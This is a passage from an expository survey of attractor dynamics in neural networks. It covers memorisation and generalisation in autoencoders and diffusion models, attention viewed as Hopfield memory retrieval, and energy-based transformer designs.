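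They argue that ordinary training encourages contraction. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, which tends to reduce how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. The whole network can stretch them by no more than the product of the layers' maximum stretching factors. Training with noisy or partly hidden images makes the network less sensitive to those changes. Training it to copy accurately works against contraction, because a network that reproduced every possible digit perfectly would not pull one digit towards another.

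An autoencoder with k = 128 was trained on MNIST, and the attractors reached from 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 samples of noise were tracked. At first, every input led to the same attractor. The number of distinct attractors then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off along with the test error.

They also scored "memorisation" by the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the training image closest to it. The score was high early in training and fell as the network became better at copying new digits. Across 30 networks trained on three image collections, with k from 2 to 512, the score was highest in networks with small codes of 2 to 16 numbers, which also copied new images worst. With k fixed at 128, the score rose when they used fewer training images.

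A high score doesn't mean the network stored a particular image. MNIST has thousands of 3s, so a typical-looking 3 from outside the training set would also closely resemble some training digit. The few attractors of a small or barely trained network may therefore be prototypes. The memories in the dense network of Boukacem and colleagues also began as one common shape.

Fumero and colleagues connect prototypes to accuracy with a bound on the copying error. Let F(x) = D(E(x)) be the network's copy of x, let z\* be the attractor nearest to the code of x, and let L be the most by which the decoder stretches distances. Then

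$$\lVert x - F(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x - D(z^*)\rVert + L\,\lVert E(x) - z^*\rVert$$

The first term on the right is the error from replacing x with the decoded attractor, and the second grows with the distance from the code to the attractor. (The paper states the bound with each term squared, which requires an extra factor of 2.) The inequality would also hold with any other set of points in place of the attractors, so it doesn't show that the network uses its attractors as prototypes.

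### Textures and unfamiliar images

Researchers can use attractors to study a trained model without its training data. Fumero and colleagues repeatedly applied the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion to 4,096 samples of noise and collected the resulting attractors. They rebuilt images from six collections, including satellite and medical pictures, as combinations of a few of these attractors. The errors were smaller than with the same number of random directions.

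Random directions are an easy baseline because they contain no information about images. When decoded, the attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns rather than recognisable objects. They seem to be parts that can be combined into many images, which makes them poor candidates for categories.

The path an image takes to an attractor can also help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Fumero and colleagues used 2,000 training images to compute attractors in a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. They scored each new image by its average distance from these attractors along its whole path. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each method misclassified as familiar when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

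| Method | SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 (scenes) | Textures | iNaturalist (species) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to training attractors | 29.6 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Distance from the training average, adjusted for spread | 82.0 | 88.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 100.0 | 100.0 | 34.5 | 86.4 |
| Copying error | 91.8 | 91.6 | 98.4 | 99.2 |

The path score did best on every collection, though its lead over the second-best method on iNaturalist was tiny. The nearest-image method averaged over 2,000 neighbours, an unusually large number that may have weakened it. Fumero and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar image may lie in the same basin as familiar ones, so the basin alone doesn't show whether an image is familiar. They therefore score the path as well as the destination.

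The researchers also tested two small language models by repeatedly feeding the final internal vectors back into the first layer. Over 300 rounds, the vectors changed less and less and stayed bounded. This suggests some contraction, but the researchers did not identify what the end states represent, and language models don't normally run in such a loop.

### Single examples and categories

Berlyand and colleagues suggest that a fixed point can serve as a label for every input in its basin. In an autoencoder that memorises, each label is a single training picture. If a network stores 2,000 digits, about 200 of the basins belong to the category "3", which is at best the union of those basins. One could classify a new digit by running the network until it settles on a training digit and using that digit's class. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not report how often this would give the right class,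 so their experiments show that exemplars have basins, but not that the inputs in a basin share its exemplar's category.

The training task doesn't favour merging similar examples, either. An autoencoder must reproduce two similar 3s separately and has enough weights to do so, whereas similar patterns in a Hopfield network merge because they interfere with one another.

The code inside the network can be just as specific. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) examines a one-hidden-layer autoencoder trained to remove noise from pictures of faces. After training on five faces, its weights contained the faces themselves. When a network memorises images in this way, each one activates little more than one hidden unit, which is close to a localist code, but for an individual face rather than for a category. After training on 10,000 faces, the weights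 instead captured statistics of the whole collection. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that attractors change in a similar way, with the basins around single examples shrinking and the network settling into new attractors that correspond to no training example.

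## How basins change in diffusion models as training data grow

The autoencoders in the previous section stored individual training examples when the training set was small, and stored fewer as it grew. Diffusion models, the standard image generators, change in a similar way, and researchers have tracked this change from two training images to more than 100,000.

### Denoising as descent on an energy

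A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, from a faint speckle to enough to hide it completely, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Each step moves the state toward images that are more probable at the current noise level. If energy means the negative logarithm of that probability, up to a scale factor, the state moves downhill, usually with some random jitter. For a network that fits K training images ξ^μ exactly, and noise of variance v, the energy is

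$$E(x) = -2v\,\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\xi^{\mu}\rVert^2}{2v}\right)$$

When the images all have the same length, this is twice the softmax retrieval energy from two sections ago with β = 1/v, apart from a constant. Removing noise therefore raises β. With the four memories (±2, ±1) from that section, the landscape has one basin when v is above 4, two when it is between 1 and 4, and four when it is below 1.

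A real network only approximates this. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Bao Pham's thesis, points out that the network's output need not be the downhill direction of any energy. If the fit were exact, denoising would always end at a training image, so anything new in the output comes from the imperfect fit.

### The moment a sample settles on a class

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, worked out when the landscape splits. In their notation, noising for a time t shrinks the original image by a factor of e^(−t) and adds noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t). Generation runs the other way, from large t to zero. They assume two classes that differ along the direction in which the data vary most, and call the variance along it Λ. A sample settles on one class at about the time t_S when

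$$\Lambda\, e^{-2t_S} = 1$$

Speciation is the moment when a sample commits to one of two classes. Before it, the noise is larger than the difference between the classes, so the sample can still end up in either. The condition for speciation is nearly the same as the variance rule for softmax memories, which says that the patterns' common average becomes unstable once their variance exceeds 1/β.

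For two clusters of points in d dimensions, each at a distance μ√d from the centre, they derive the landscape explicitly. The state's position q along the line between the clusters moves downhill in

$$V(q,t) = \frac{q^2}{2} - 2\mu^2 \log\cosh\left(q\,e^{-t}\sqrt{d}\right)$$

At large t, the potential has a single valley around q = 0. As t falls, a ridge rises in the middle of the valley, creating a double well with one class on each side.

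The exact moment depends on the definition. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) defines it by the curvature of the probability, and contrasts this with using the fixed points of the denoising motion. In the two-cluster example, the ridge in V appears about 0.35 units of t earlier in denoising than the formula for t_S gives. Biroli and colleagues treat the constant as a convention.

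The researchers tested the prediction by stopping the denoising at time t, cloning the state, and letting both copies continue with independent noise. If the class is not yet determined at time t, the copies end in the same class half the time, and if it is determined, they always do. The researchers ran the test on five datasets, each with two classes, such as pandas and seashores, and used an image classifier to label the results.

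| Dataset | Λ | Predicted t_S | Noise variance at t_S (maximum 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 | 67% |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 | 87% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 94% |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 | 98% |

In all five cases, agreement rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 around the predicted time, and the curves had similar shapes once time was divided by t_S. The class is therefore determined while most of the noise is still present.

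The theory predicts a sudden switch only when Λ is very large, and at these values the change was gradual. The rule also assumes that classes differ along the main direction of variation. Two breeds of dog may differ along a direction with much less variance, and would then separate later. *Score Shocks* (2026) summarises work by Li and Chen, who derived bounds on the time window in which a given feature appears, without assuming infinitely many dimensions. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) applies Biroli and colleagues' criteria to discrete data.

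Under an exact fit, a second change follows, which Biroli and colleagues call collapse: the state falls into the basin of one training example. If the examples come from the two clusters, each with variance σ², the number n needed to delay the collapse until time t_C is

$$n = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{e^{2t_C} - 1}\right)^{d/2}$$

With more training data, the collapse happens later, but the delay grows extremely slowly. In 100 dimensions with σ = 1, the collapse occurs at t = 1 with about 1,400 examples, and delaying it to t = 0.5 takes about 9 billion. Cloning experiments confirmed the theory on real images, but only with training sets of 200 to 2,000 images. With larger sets, the landscape was too jagged for the network to reproduce.

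### Copies, repeats and new images

In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) expected that when the network can't fit every example, the collapse would be replaced by new attractors that match no training example, as happens in an overloaded associative memory. Pham's thesis reports the experiments in full.

They trained 38 models on each of four image collections: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothes, small CIFAR-10 photographs and LSUN pictures of churches. The training sets ranged from two images to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on, and they sorted these into three types:

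- A memorised image nearly duplicates a training image.
- A spurious image has no near-duplicate in the training set but has one among the generated images.
- A generalised image has no near-duplicate in either set.

The spurious type is based on the idea that independent runs from different noise rarely produce the same image unless an attractor draws them to it. For example, the clothing model repeatedly produced a spurious image of a shirt with one sleeve, after training on a set that included shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

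As the training set grew, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised images rose. For CIFAR-10, most of this change happened between about 2,000 and 16,000 training images. Spurious images appeared in between and then declined, so Pham and colleagues interpret them as the first sign of generalisation. The thesis adds that these images may not cause generalisation.

Spurious images peaked at only about 4% of the output, with a training set of 5,862 CIFAR-10 images. Generating eight times as many images as in the training set, instead of four, raised this to about 6%, so the measured share depends on how many images are generated. The test also can't distinguish a continuous surface of possible images from a very large number of separate attractors. If a model trained on 5,862 images had a million equally likely attractors, only about 2% of the 23,448 images generated would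 share an attractor with another, and the rest would count as generalised. The researchers also chose the similarity thresholds by eye for each training set size, which makes the small spurious share less certain than the overall trend.

### Points on a circle

Pham and colleagues showed the same sequence in a two-dimensional example by training a small network on different numbers of points from a circle of radius 1.

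With two training points, the energy had a separate minimum at each. With nine, some generated samples gathered at new places where the energy was lower than at the nearby training points. An exact fit would have returned every sample to one of the nine, so the new minima came from the network's smoothing. Similarly, in the six-unit Hopfield network, the prototype had lower energy than the three examples that produced it.

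With 1,000 points, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. For infinitely many points, the thesis derives the energy at a distance R from the centre:

$$E(R) = R^2 + 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log I_0(2\beta R) \approx (R-1)^2 \quad \text{for large } \beta$$

where I₀ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. The angle doesn't appear in the formula, so every point on the ring has the same energy. A state at a distance of 1.2 moves in to the ring and keeps its angle. If something then pushes it off the ring, it returns, but if something pushes it along the ring, it stays where it lands.

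### The size and sharpness of a basin

Pham and colleagues measured basins in the image models by adding noise to a generated image, removing it with a deterministic sampler, and checking whether the same image came back. They increased the noise until fewer than 80% of 20 noisy copies returned to the original. They then used the largest distance from which the image could still be recovered as the radius of a ball, and reported the ball's volume as the size of the basin.

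Memorised images had the largest basins, spurious images had smaller ones, and generalised images had almost none. As the training set grew, the basins of memorised images shrank toward the size of those of spurious images.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a basin with a radius only 1% larger has a volume about 20 trillion times larger. The ranking of basins by volume is therefore more informative than the size of the gaps between them. Something may still attract the state even when the basin around a generalised image is tiny. On the ring, noise usually shifts the angle, so the state returns to the ring at a different point, which this test would record as a failure.

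Curvature helps with that problem because it distinguishes flat directions from steep ones. The researchers collected the network's outputs at many slightly disturbed copies of an image and calculated how strongly those outputs pointed back in each direction. Memorised and spurious images generally had fewer flat directions than generalised ones, as expected if generalised images lie on a surface. The separation was clear for digits and churches at many training set sizes, but for CIFAR-10 the three types overlapped heavily at every size.

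The same ordering appeared in a few hand-picked examples from Stable Diffusion. Prompts known to reproduce training pictures led to sharp minima. Some other prompts produced the same room on every run, but with a different rug or curtains from the training picture, and these minima were less sharp. The examples illustrate the ordering more than they test it, since they cover so few images.

### Why larger models change later

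To memorise, a network has to form a separate, steep-sided basin around every training image. A larger network has more weights, so it can fit more images before it starts to smooth neighbouring ones together. The number of training images relative to the size of the network corresponds to the number of patterns per unit in a Hopfield network.

| Dataset | Weights | Training images at the spurious peak |
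|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9 million | 2,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.7 million | 5,862 |
| LSUN churches | 27.4 million | 4,862 |
| LSUN churches | 109.7 million | 6,086 |

Quadrupling the number of weights moved the peak by a factor of 2.3 for CIFAR-10 but only 1.25 for churches, so these results don't establish a simple law relating the peak to model size.

The transition points may depend on the training schedule as well as the network's capacity. Pham's thesis cites work by Bonnaire and colleagues, who found that the time at which a model begins to memorise grows in proportion to the size of its training set. But every CIFAR-10 model in the thesis trained for 500,000 steps of up to 128 images, so a model with 2,000 images saw each one about 32,000 times, while a model with all 50,000 saw each one about 1,280 times. With longer training, the models might have memorised the larger sets as well.

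### Basins from predicting each part

Text consists of separate tokens, so a text model has no smooth landscape to descend. D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* that basins can form without an energy function if a network learns to predict each part of a pattern from the rest.

The network's units take values of +1 and −1, as in Hopfield's network. Training maximises each unit's conditional likelihood, which is the probability of its correct value given all the other units. Training sets each unit's incoming weights separately, so the weights are generally asymmetric and the usual Hopfield energy no longer applies.

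Let M be the margin of unit i in a training pattern x, meaning how strongly the other units push it toward its correct value. As Pham's thesis shows, each pattern changes the weight between units i and m in proportion to

$$x_i\,x_m\left[1 - \tanh M\right]$$

The product x_i x_m is Hebb's rule. The bracketed term is 1 when M = 0, about 0.24 when M = 1 and about 0.005 when M = 3. Training therefore begins as ordinary Hebbian learning and then concentrates on the units with the weakest support, which raises the smallest margins.

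Large margins create basins because a unit with strong support keeps its correct value even when some other units are wrong. On a scale where the input from a random pattern has a typical size of 1, flipping a fraction ρ of the units shifts the input by about 2√ρ. A margin of 1 therefore withstands the typical disturbance from flipping up to a quarter of the units. By Gardner and Derrida's formula, a margin of 1 is possible with about 0.52 random patterns per unit, nearly four times the limit of Hopfield's rule. In simulations with 250 units, the measured basins were larger than this estimate at every load.

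D'Amico and colleagues found that their network had larger basins than any classical Hopfield rule gives. With more training examples, the network also formed attractors that resembled examples it had never seen. The data included handwritten digits and proteins.

### Training sentences and unseen sentences

The text diffusion models in the thesis learn by a similar kind of prediction. Noise replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and the network estimates the probability of every possible clean token. Since a random token looks like any other, the network has to make this estimate at every position, and it can revise a token several times.

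Pham trained 162 of these models, with about 24, 135 or 384 million weights, on between 0.01% and 100% of the LM1B text collection. He then replaced some of the tokens in 5,000 training passages and 5,000 unseen ones, and counted how many of the original tokens the models restored by denoising.

With little training data, the models restored the training passages perfectly but failed on unseen ones. A small model trained on about 0.07% of the data changed every token of an unseen passage, including those already correct. As the data grew, recovery fell for training passages and rose for unseen ones until the two rates were the same. The larger models needed more data to reach this point. In the thesis's terms, basins shrink around training sentences and grow around unseen ones.

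The evidence for shrinking basins is stronger than the evidence for growing ones. A model can restore a missing "the" because the grammar requires it, even if that sentence is not an attractor, and Pham acknowledges that high recovery alone doesn't prove a basin. When the model always chose the most probable token, an intact unseen passage stayed unchanged, but a corrupted one was never fully recovered. The passage is therefore a fixed point but not clearly an attractor, because some small disturbances persist.

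Pham proposes that the basin is flat, like the ring, and that the state moves to another wording of the same sentence. The replacement tokens usually made sense, which fits this idea, but he did not test whether the sentences kept their meaning. Some tokens remained almost certain even in the models that generalised. He suggests that these are function words and fixed phrases, which would make them small pieces of recall within a new sentence.

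### One basin per category or a continuous surface

Krotov and colleagues allow a memory to be either a single point or a whole surface of equal energy. The ring is one attractor in this sense, and its basin contains every state that flows to any part of it. A category could work the same way. For example, all the handwritten 3s might lie on one surface and all the 8s on another, each with its own basin.

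In this version, categories still have a border between them, but members of a category no longer end in the same state. The surface a state reaches would determine its category, and its position on that surface would preserve its individual features, such as the slant of a 3. The basin would have no single prototype or exemplar at the bottom. Disturbances that make an image look less like a 3 would die out, while those that turn it into a different 3 would remain.

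Pham's three types don't use class labels, so they can't show whether the 3s and the 8s lie on separate surfaces or on the same one. If they share a surface, an image could drift from one category to the other without crossing a ridge, and the basin would no longer define the category.

In the cloning experiments, copies made late in denoising nearly always finished in the same class, which favours separation, at least for classes as different as pandas and seashores. The experiments also show that separation depends on the noise level, since both classes share one basin at high noise and each has its own below the speciation point. At still lower noise, a class may break up into single examples if the model memorises, or spread over a surface if it generalises. A category in a diffusion model is therefore a basin only over some range of noise, much as a group of softmax memories shares a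 basin only over some range of β.

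## Attention as one step of memory retrieval

A diffusion model denoises an image over many steps, so its state can gradually fall into a basin. In a transformer, each attention stage runs only once. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that the formula for attention is almost the same as a single update of the softmax memory, but the match requires conditions that trained language models mostly don't meet.

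### From the softmax update to attention

An attention head multiplies each token's vector y_j by three learned matrices to get a query q_j = W_Q y_j, a key k_j = W_K y_j and a value v_j = W_V y_j. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and values determine what the head passes on. For a position with query q, the head computes

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_l}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j p_j\,v_j, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

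where d_k is the length of a key. With keys of 64 numbers, β is 1/8.

If a softmax memory stores the keys as its patterns and starts its state at the query, one update moves the state to Σ p_j k_j, with the same weights p_j that attention uses. Attention differs only in averaging the values instead of the keys.

Ramsauer and colleagues turn the memory update into standard attention by first multiplying the updated state by another matrix, M. The updated state is a weighted average of the keys k_j, so multiplying it by M gives the same weighted average of the vectors M k_j. This is attention with values M k_j. They then replace the product M W_K with a single free matrix, W_V, which gives standard attention.

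That replacement is a substantial change because a free value can carry information that the key leaves out. In the base version of BERT, an early language model from Google, a token's vector has 768 numbers and a key has 64, and a value of the form M k_j can depend only on those 64.

### What a transformer adds

If the patterns stay fixed and the update repeats, the softmax memory is guaranteed to settle because its energy falls. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the state itself converges if only finitely many stationary points have the final energy.

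In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers*, Shim (2021) pointed out early that this theory leaves out much of a real transformer, including the learned matrices and the feedforward layers. The table lists the main additions and how each affects the guarantee.

| Addition | Effect on the guarantee of settling |
|---|---|
| Separate value weights | Break it, because the output need not be a downhill step |
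| One step per layer, with new weights each time | Leaves the single step intact, but no rule repeats until the state stops |
| Patterns that change with the input | Harmless while the keys stay fixed, but the proof fails once the keys move along with the state |
| Many heads | Break it unless the heads' weights match in a particular way |
| Residual addition | Breaks it, because the state can grow without limit |
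| Causal mask | Leaves an energy for each position, given fixed earlier tokens |
| Feedforward layers | Break it unless their weights also match in a particular way |

Separate value weights can prevent the state from settling. For example, with the four memories (±2, ±1) and β = 2, the ordinary update takes the state (0.5, 0.8) to a point near the memory (2, 1). If each value is the negative of its key, the state moves to (−1.93, −0.92), then (2.00, 0.95), then (−2.00, −0.96), and alternates forever between points near (2, 1) and (−2, −1).

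Residual addition causes a different problem. A full downhill step on the softmax energy replaces the old state with the weighted average, but a transformer adds the average to the old state. If the values equal the keys and the four memories are the same as before, the state goes from (0.5, 0.8) to (2.43, 1.72), then to (4.43, 2.72) and then to (6.43, 3.72). Its direction approaches that of (2, 1), but its length keeps growing.

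Shim explains that the state grows because adding the average is a gradient step on only the logarithmic term of the energy, without the squared-length term that kept the state finite. Normalisation, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size, can counter this growth. But most current language models normalise only the copy of the vector passed to each stage, so the residual stream itself can still grow.

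A causal mask stops a position from attending to later ones. Ramsauer and colleagues show that each position t still has its own softmax energy, built from the first t keys. A single energy for all positions is harder to find, because earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. Hopfield's convergence proof excludes a similar asymmetry.

### How widely BERT heads average

Ramsauer and colleagues used the match to classify the heads of BERT, which Google trained in 2018 to fill in missing words. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole passage. For each head, they sorted the softmax weights from largest to smallest and counted how many it took to reach a total of 0.90, a number they called k. A head that spread its attention evenly over 512 tokens would have k = 461, while one that put 90% of its weight on a single token would have k = 1.

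They then took the median of k over many passages and divided the heads into four classes according to N, the number of tokens.

| Class | Median k | Range for N = 512 | Where the class is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, very broad averaging | Above N/2 | Above 256 | First layers |
| II, broad | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III, medium | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| IV, narrow | N/32 or less | 16 or less | Layers 6 to 8 |

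The narrowest heads are in the middle layers, so the heads do not narrow steadily from the first layer to the last. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that class III heads gather the information needed for the task. They also propose replacing class I heads with a fixed bell-shaped average over positions, which would need 1,024 learned numbers per head instead of 98,304 for the query and key matrices.

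In a smaller BERT, trained on passages of 128 tokens to see when the classes form, many heads in the middle layers narrowed to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, around the time of a large drop in the loss. These heads then hardly changed during the rest of the 1.45 million steps.

Ramsauer and colleagues describe most of these heads as operating in metastable states, their term for fixed points that average several similar patterns. But k comes from a single application of the softmax, so it measures how widely a head averages, not where repeated updates would lead. In the four-memory example at β = 2, a state at (0.1, 0.1) gives the memories weights of 41%, 28%, 19% and 12%. Reaching 90% takes all four, so k = 4, and the head would appear to average all the memories. But if the update repeats, the state ends near (2, 1), where one memory has 98% of the weight and k = 1.

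The count also doesn't depend on the values. A head whose values would make the state cycle forever can have the same k as one whose values would make it settle. The BERT results are therefore a useful description of attention patterns, but they don't show that any head has a basin.

### Large steps and the missing hidden state

Some later work makes the memory side of the match more precise. Villatoro's theorem of August 2026, by which states in the low-energy core of a basin can't jump out of it, covers partial and overlong steps as well as full ones:

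$$x^{\text{new}} = (1-\theta)\,x + \theta\sum_j p_j\,k_j, \qquad 0 < \theta < 2$$

Setting θ = 1 gives the ordinary update. The result holds for any θ in the range, however sharp the softmax is. Beyond θ ≈ 2, the steps can overshoot so far that the attractor repels nearby states.

The residual sum x + Σ p_j k_j points in the same direction as the step at θ = ½ but is exactly twice as long, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Villatoro also assumes a single query and fixed memories, whereas in a transformer all the tokens change from layer to layer.

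Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, found that the standard match between attention and memory retrieval leaves out the history of the network's hidden units. The continuous network that Krotov and Hopfield published in 2020 has visible units that hold the pattern and hidden units that hold its overlap with each memory, and both take time to respond. The network reproduces attention only in the limit where the hidden units respond instantly and so keep no trace of their earlier activity.

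Masumura and Taki put the delay back. In their version, each layer n blends its own query-key scores with those of the layers before it:

$$h_n = \alpha\,h_{n-1} + (1-\alpha)\,q_n K_n^{\top}$$

The softmax then acts on h_n instead of the current scores. At α = 0.5, the current layer contributes half the total, the previous one a quarter, and so on. The change adds no learned weights.

They trained GPT-2 models, an older OpenAI design, on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 22.87 to 20.70 in the small model and from 20.85 to 19.61 in the medium one. With the newer Llama design, it fell only from 14.49 to 14.29. Among image classifiers tested on CIFAR-100 photographs, the largest model's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 75.8%, while the smallest model's fell slightly.

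The same α also sets how much of the old state each layer keeps, so the experiments don't separate the effect of carrying attention scores between layers from that of changing the residual connection. The gains also don't show that the models settle into a stable state. Masumura and Taki note that they let the two connection matrices between visible and hidden units differ, which violates the assumption under which the energy falls.

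### Transformer layers as downhill steps

The other approach is to change the transformer until it fits the theory. In May 2026, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, worked out which weights have to match for a layer to be a downhill step. In attention, each head must use its key matrix for the values as well, and its query matrix to write the output back to the residual stream. The update is then the downhill gradient of

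$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{\text{heads}}\log\sum_j \exp\left(\beta\,(W_Q x)\cdot k_j\right)$$

with the keys of the current and earlier tokens held fixed.

When the output matrix matches the query matrix, it converts each head's gradient back to the shared space, where the gradients can be added. This also answers Shim's earlier objection to multiple heads, which was that adding their gradients makes no sense because each head compares tokens in its own distorted version of the space.

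Most recent language models use a gated feedforward network, which multiplies two transformed copies of a token's vector and maps the product back to the residual stream. This step also lowers the energy if the output matrix is the transpose of one of the two input matrices. Rotary position codes, a common way to encode word order, complicate the analysis because they make the effective weights depend on the positions of both tokens. Xu and colleagues used a simpler position code.

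They tested these layers in language models with around a hundred million weights. The matched attention had half as many weights as the attention in comparable Llama models, but perplexity rose only slightly. Perplexity rose more with the matched feedforward layers, which had a third fewer weights. Two downhill steps per layer worked better than one, and with two the matched attention could outperform the standard version. Three or more steps gave no consistent gain.

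Running an ordinary layer twice gave little or no improvement, so the second step is evidence that the energy view suggested a useful design. But each layer has its own energy, and the state takes only one or two steps on it before moving to the next layer, so the state never settles at a minimum of any layer's energy.

### Architectures built to descend an energy

Other designs give the whole network one energy and apply the same layer repeatedly. Benjamin Hoover and colleagues introduced the Energy Transformer in 2023, with an energy based on the Hopfield one. Hu, Zou and Xu (2026), in *HYPER-SET*, presented a successor at the ICLR conference in 2026. Its energy is

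$$E = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{h,i}\log\sum_j e^{\beta\,z_i^h\cdot z_j^h} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,m}\mathrm{ReLU}(d_m\cdot x_i)^2$$

where x_i is the vector of token i, z_i^h is its projection in head h, and the d_m are learned directions. Normalisation keeps the projections at fixed lengths.

The attention term has the opposite sign to the one in the softmax memory, so lowering the energy pushes the tokens apart, which is the reverse of memory retrieval. Hu and colleagues chose this because tokens that all attract one another can collapse into nearly identical vectors. The feedforward term is the energy of a dense associative memory with a rectified square. It draws tokens toward the learned directions, so the feedforward stage is the part of this design that resembles memory retrieval.

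The table compares the percentage of correct answers from image classifiers that apply a single layer 12 times. Hu and colleagues ran all the models themselves, including the competing Energy Transformer.

| Model | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer layer | 2.38 | 89.9 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Energy Transformer | 2.39 | 76.4 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
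| Hyper-SET | 2.39 | 90.1 | 63.4 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| Wider Hyper-SET | 3.40 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 |

Hyper-SET matches or beats the standard transformer layer on the smaller datasets but falls behind on ImageNet-1K, the largest. A wide version with 12 separate layers nearly matches the standard model's accuracy there, 67.2% against 67.9%, with a fifth fewer weights. Hyper-SET needed twice as many passes and a much wider feedforward stage to come close to the standard transformer at reconstructing partly hidden images.

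Hyper-SET solved 54.7% of hard Sudoku puzzles and the standard transformer solved 49.3%, both with 24 passes. The Energy Transformer solved essentially none. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of passes to 48 without retraining, Hyper-SET reached 57.2% and the standard transformer 51.2%.

The measured energy fell over the passes on both Sudoku and CIFAR-10, though the design doesn't guarantee this, because the network learns its own step sizes and these could be negative. When every step size was fixed at 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 25.8%.

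Falling energy is some evidence that a state is moving toward a minimum, but not that it has reached one. The extra passes still improved the Sudoku answers, so at least some states had not settled after 24 passes. The usual definition of an attractor also requires the network to repeat one fixed map, but this network doesn't, because its step sizes depend on the pass number and the original input.

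### Does a language model need an energy?

An ordinary language model has none of these constraints. It is trained to predict the next token, and it produces its output after a fixed number of layers, whether or not its activations have settled.

Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, models tokens as points that move continuously on a circle, or more generally an ellipsoid, under attention with constant weights. On a sphere, the known energy applies only if W_QᵀW_K is symmetric and equal to W_V. Every set of tokens then converges to a resting state. Randomly chosen matrices have zero probability of satisfying these equations exactly, and ordinary training doesn't enforce them.

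A small case shows what can happen otherwise. Put three tokens on a circle and use the value matrix

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which stretches vectors and turns them by 45 degrees. By the formulas that Mireles James proves, three tokens at the same point travel around the circle together forever, and each lap takes 2π units of time. If they start slightly apart, each lap shrinks the gaps to about 0.2% of their previous size. No energy can fall all the way around this loop, because it would have to return to its starting value after one lap.

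Simulations with other weights gave strong evidence of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow. In a system of 60 tokens, at least 26 independent kinds of small disturbance grew over time. The systems were idealised, with hand-chosen weights, so they show that attention can behave this way but not that trained models do.

Measurements of trained weights suggest that real models are far from the symmetric case. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) scores the symmetry of W_QᵀW_K on a scale where a perfectly symmetric matrix gets 1. The median over layers is 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Phi-1, a small Microsoft model. Symmetry alone would not be enough, because the value matrix must match too.

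Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, asked whether an energy would be useful to a model that had one. They relaxed the known conditions to allow some asymmetry and several heads, but the proofs still require continuous time and closely matched weights. They then trained a repeated attention layer to solve Sudoku and measured its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small disturbances grow or shrink. A negative exponent means nearby states converge.

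The most accurate models had exponents close to zero, often about +0.1. At +0.1, a disturbance grows by about 10% per step, or fivefold over the 16 steps used in training. Models with symmetric weights and an energy had negative exponents and lower accuracy. A training penalty that pushed the weights toward the energy conditions also lowered accuracy. The single-head version failed to fit even the training puzzles, perhaps because one head was too few.

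These networks lacked masks, position codes and feedforward layers, so the results may not carry over to full language models. Hyper-SET, which uses a different energy function and includes a feedforward stage, beat a standard transformer on Sudoku, so the penalty experiment is evidence against one set of constraints more than against energy functions in general.

A defender of the energy view can also argue that requiring symmetric weights does little to limit what a network can represent. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) cites evidence that networks with symmetric weights can represent the same functions as other networks if they are wide enough. This suggests that one could build a capable model that has an energy function, but it doesn't show that existing models have one.

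The number of layers still to run is also a trivial energy for any transformer, since it falls at every step and reaches its minimum at the output. But it is the same for every input, so it is useless for explaining categories. An informative energy has to depend on the activations and have separate minima for separate categories, and nobody has derived one for a standard trained language model.

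But a system can have basins without an energy function, and even the loop of rotating tokens attracts nearby states. Whether trained transformers have basins therefore has to be measured directly, for example by disturbing the activations and checking whether the effect dies out.

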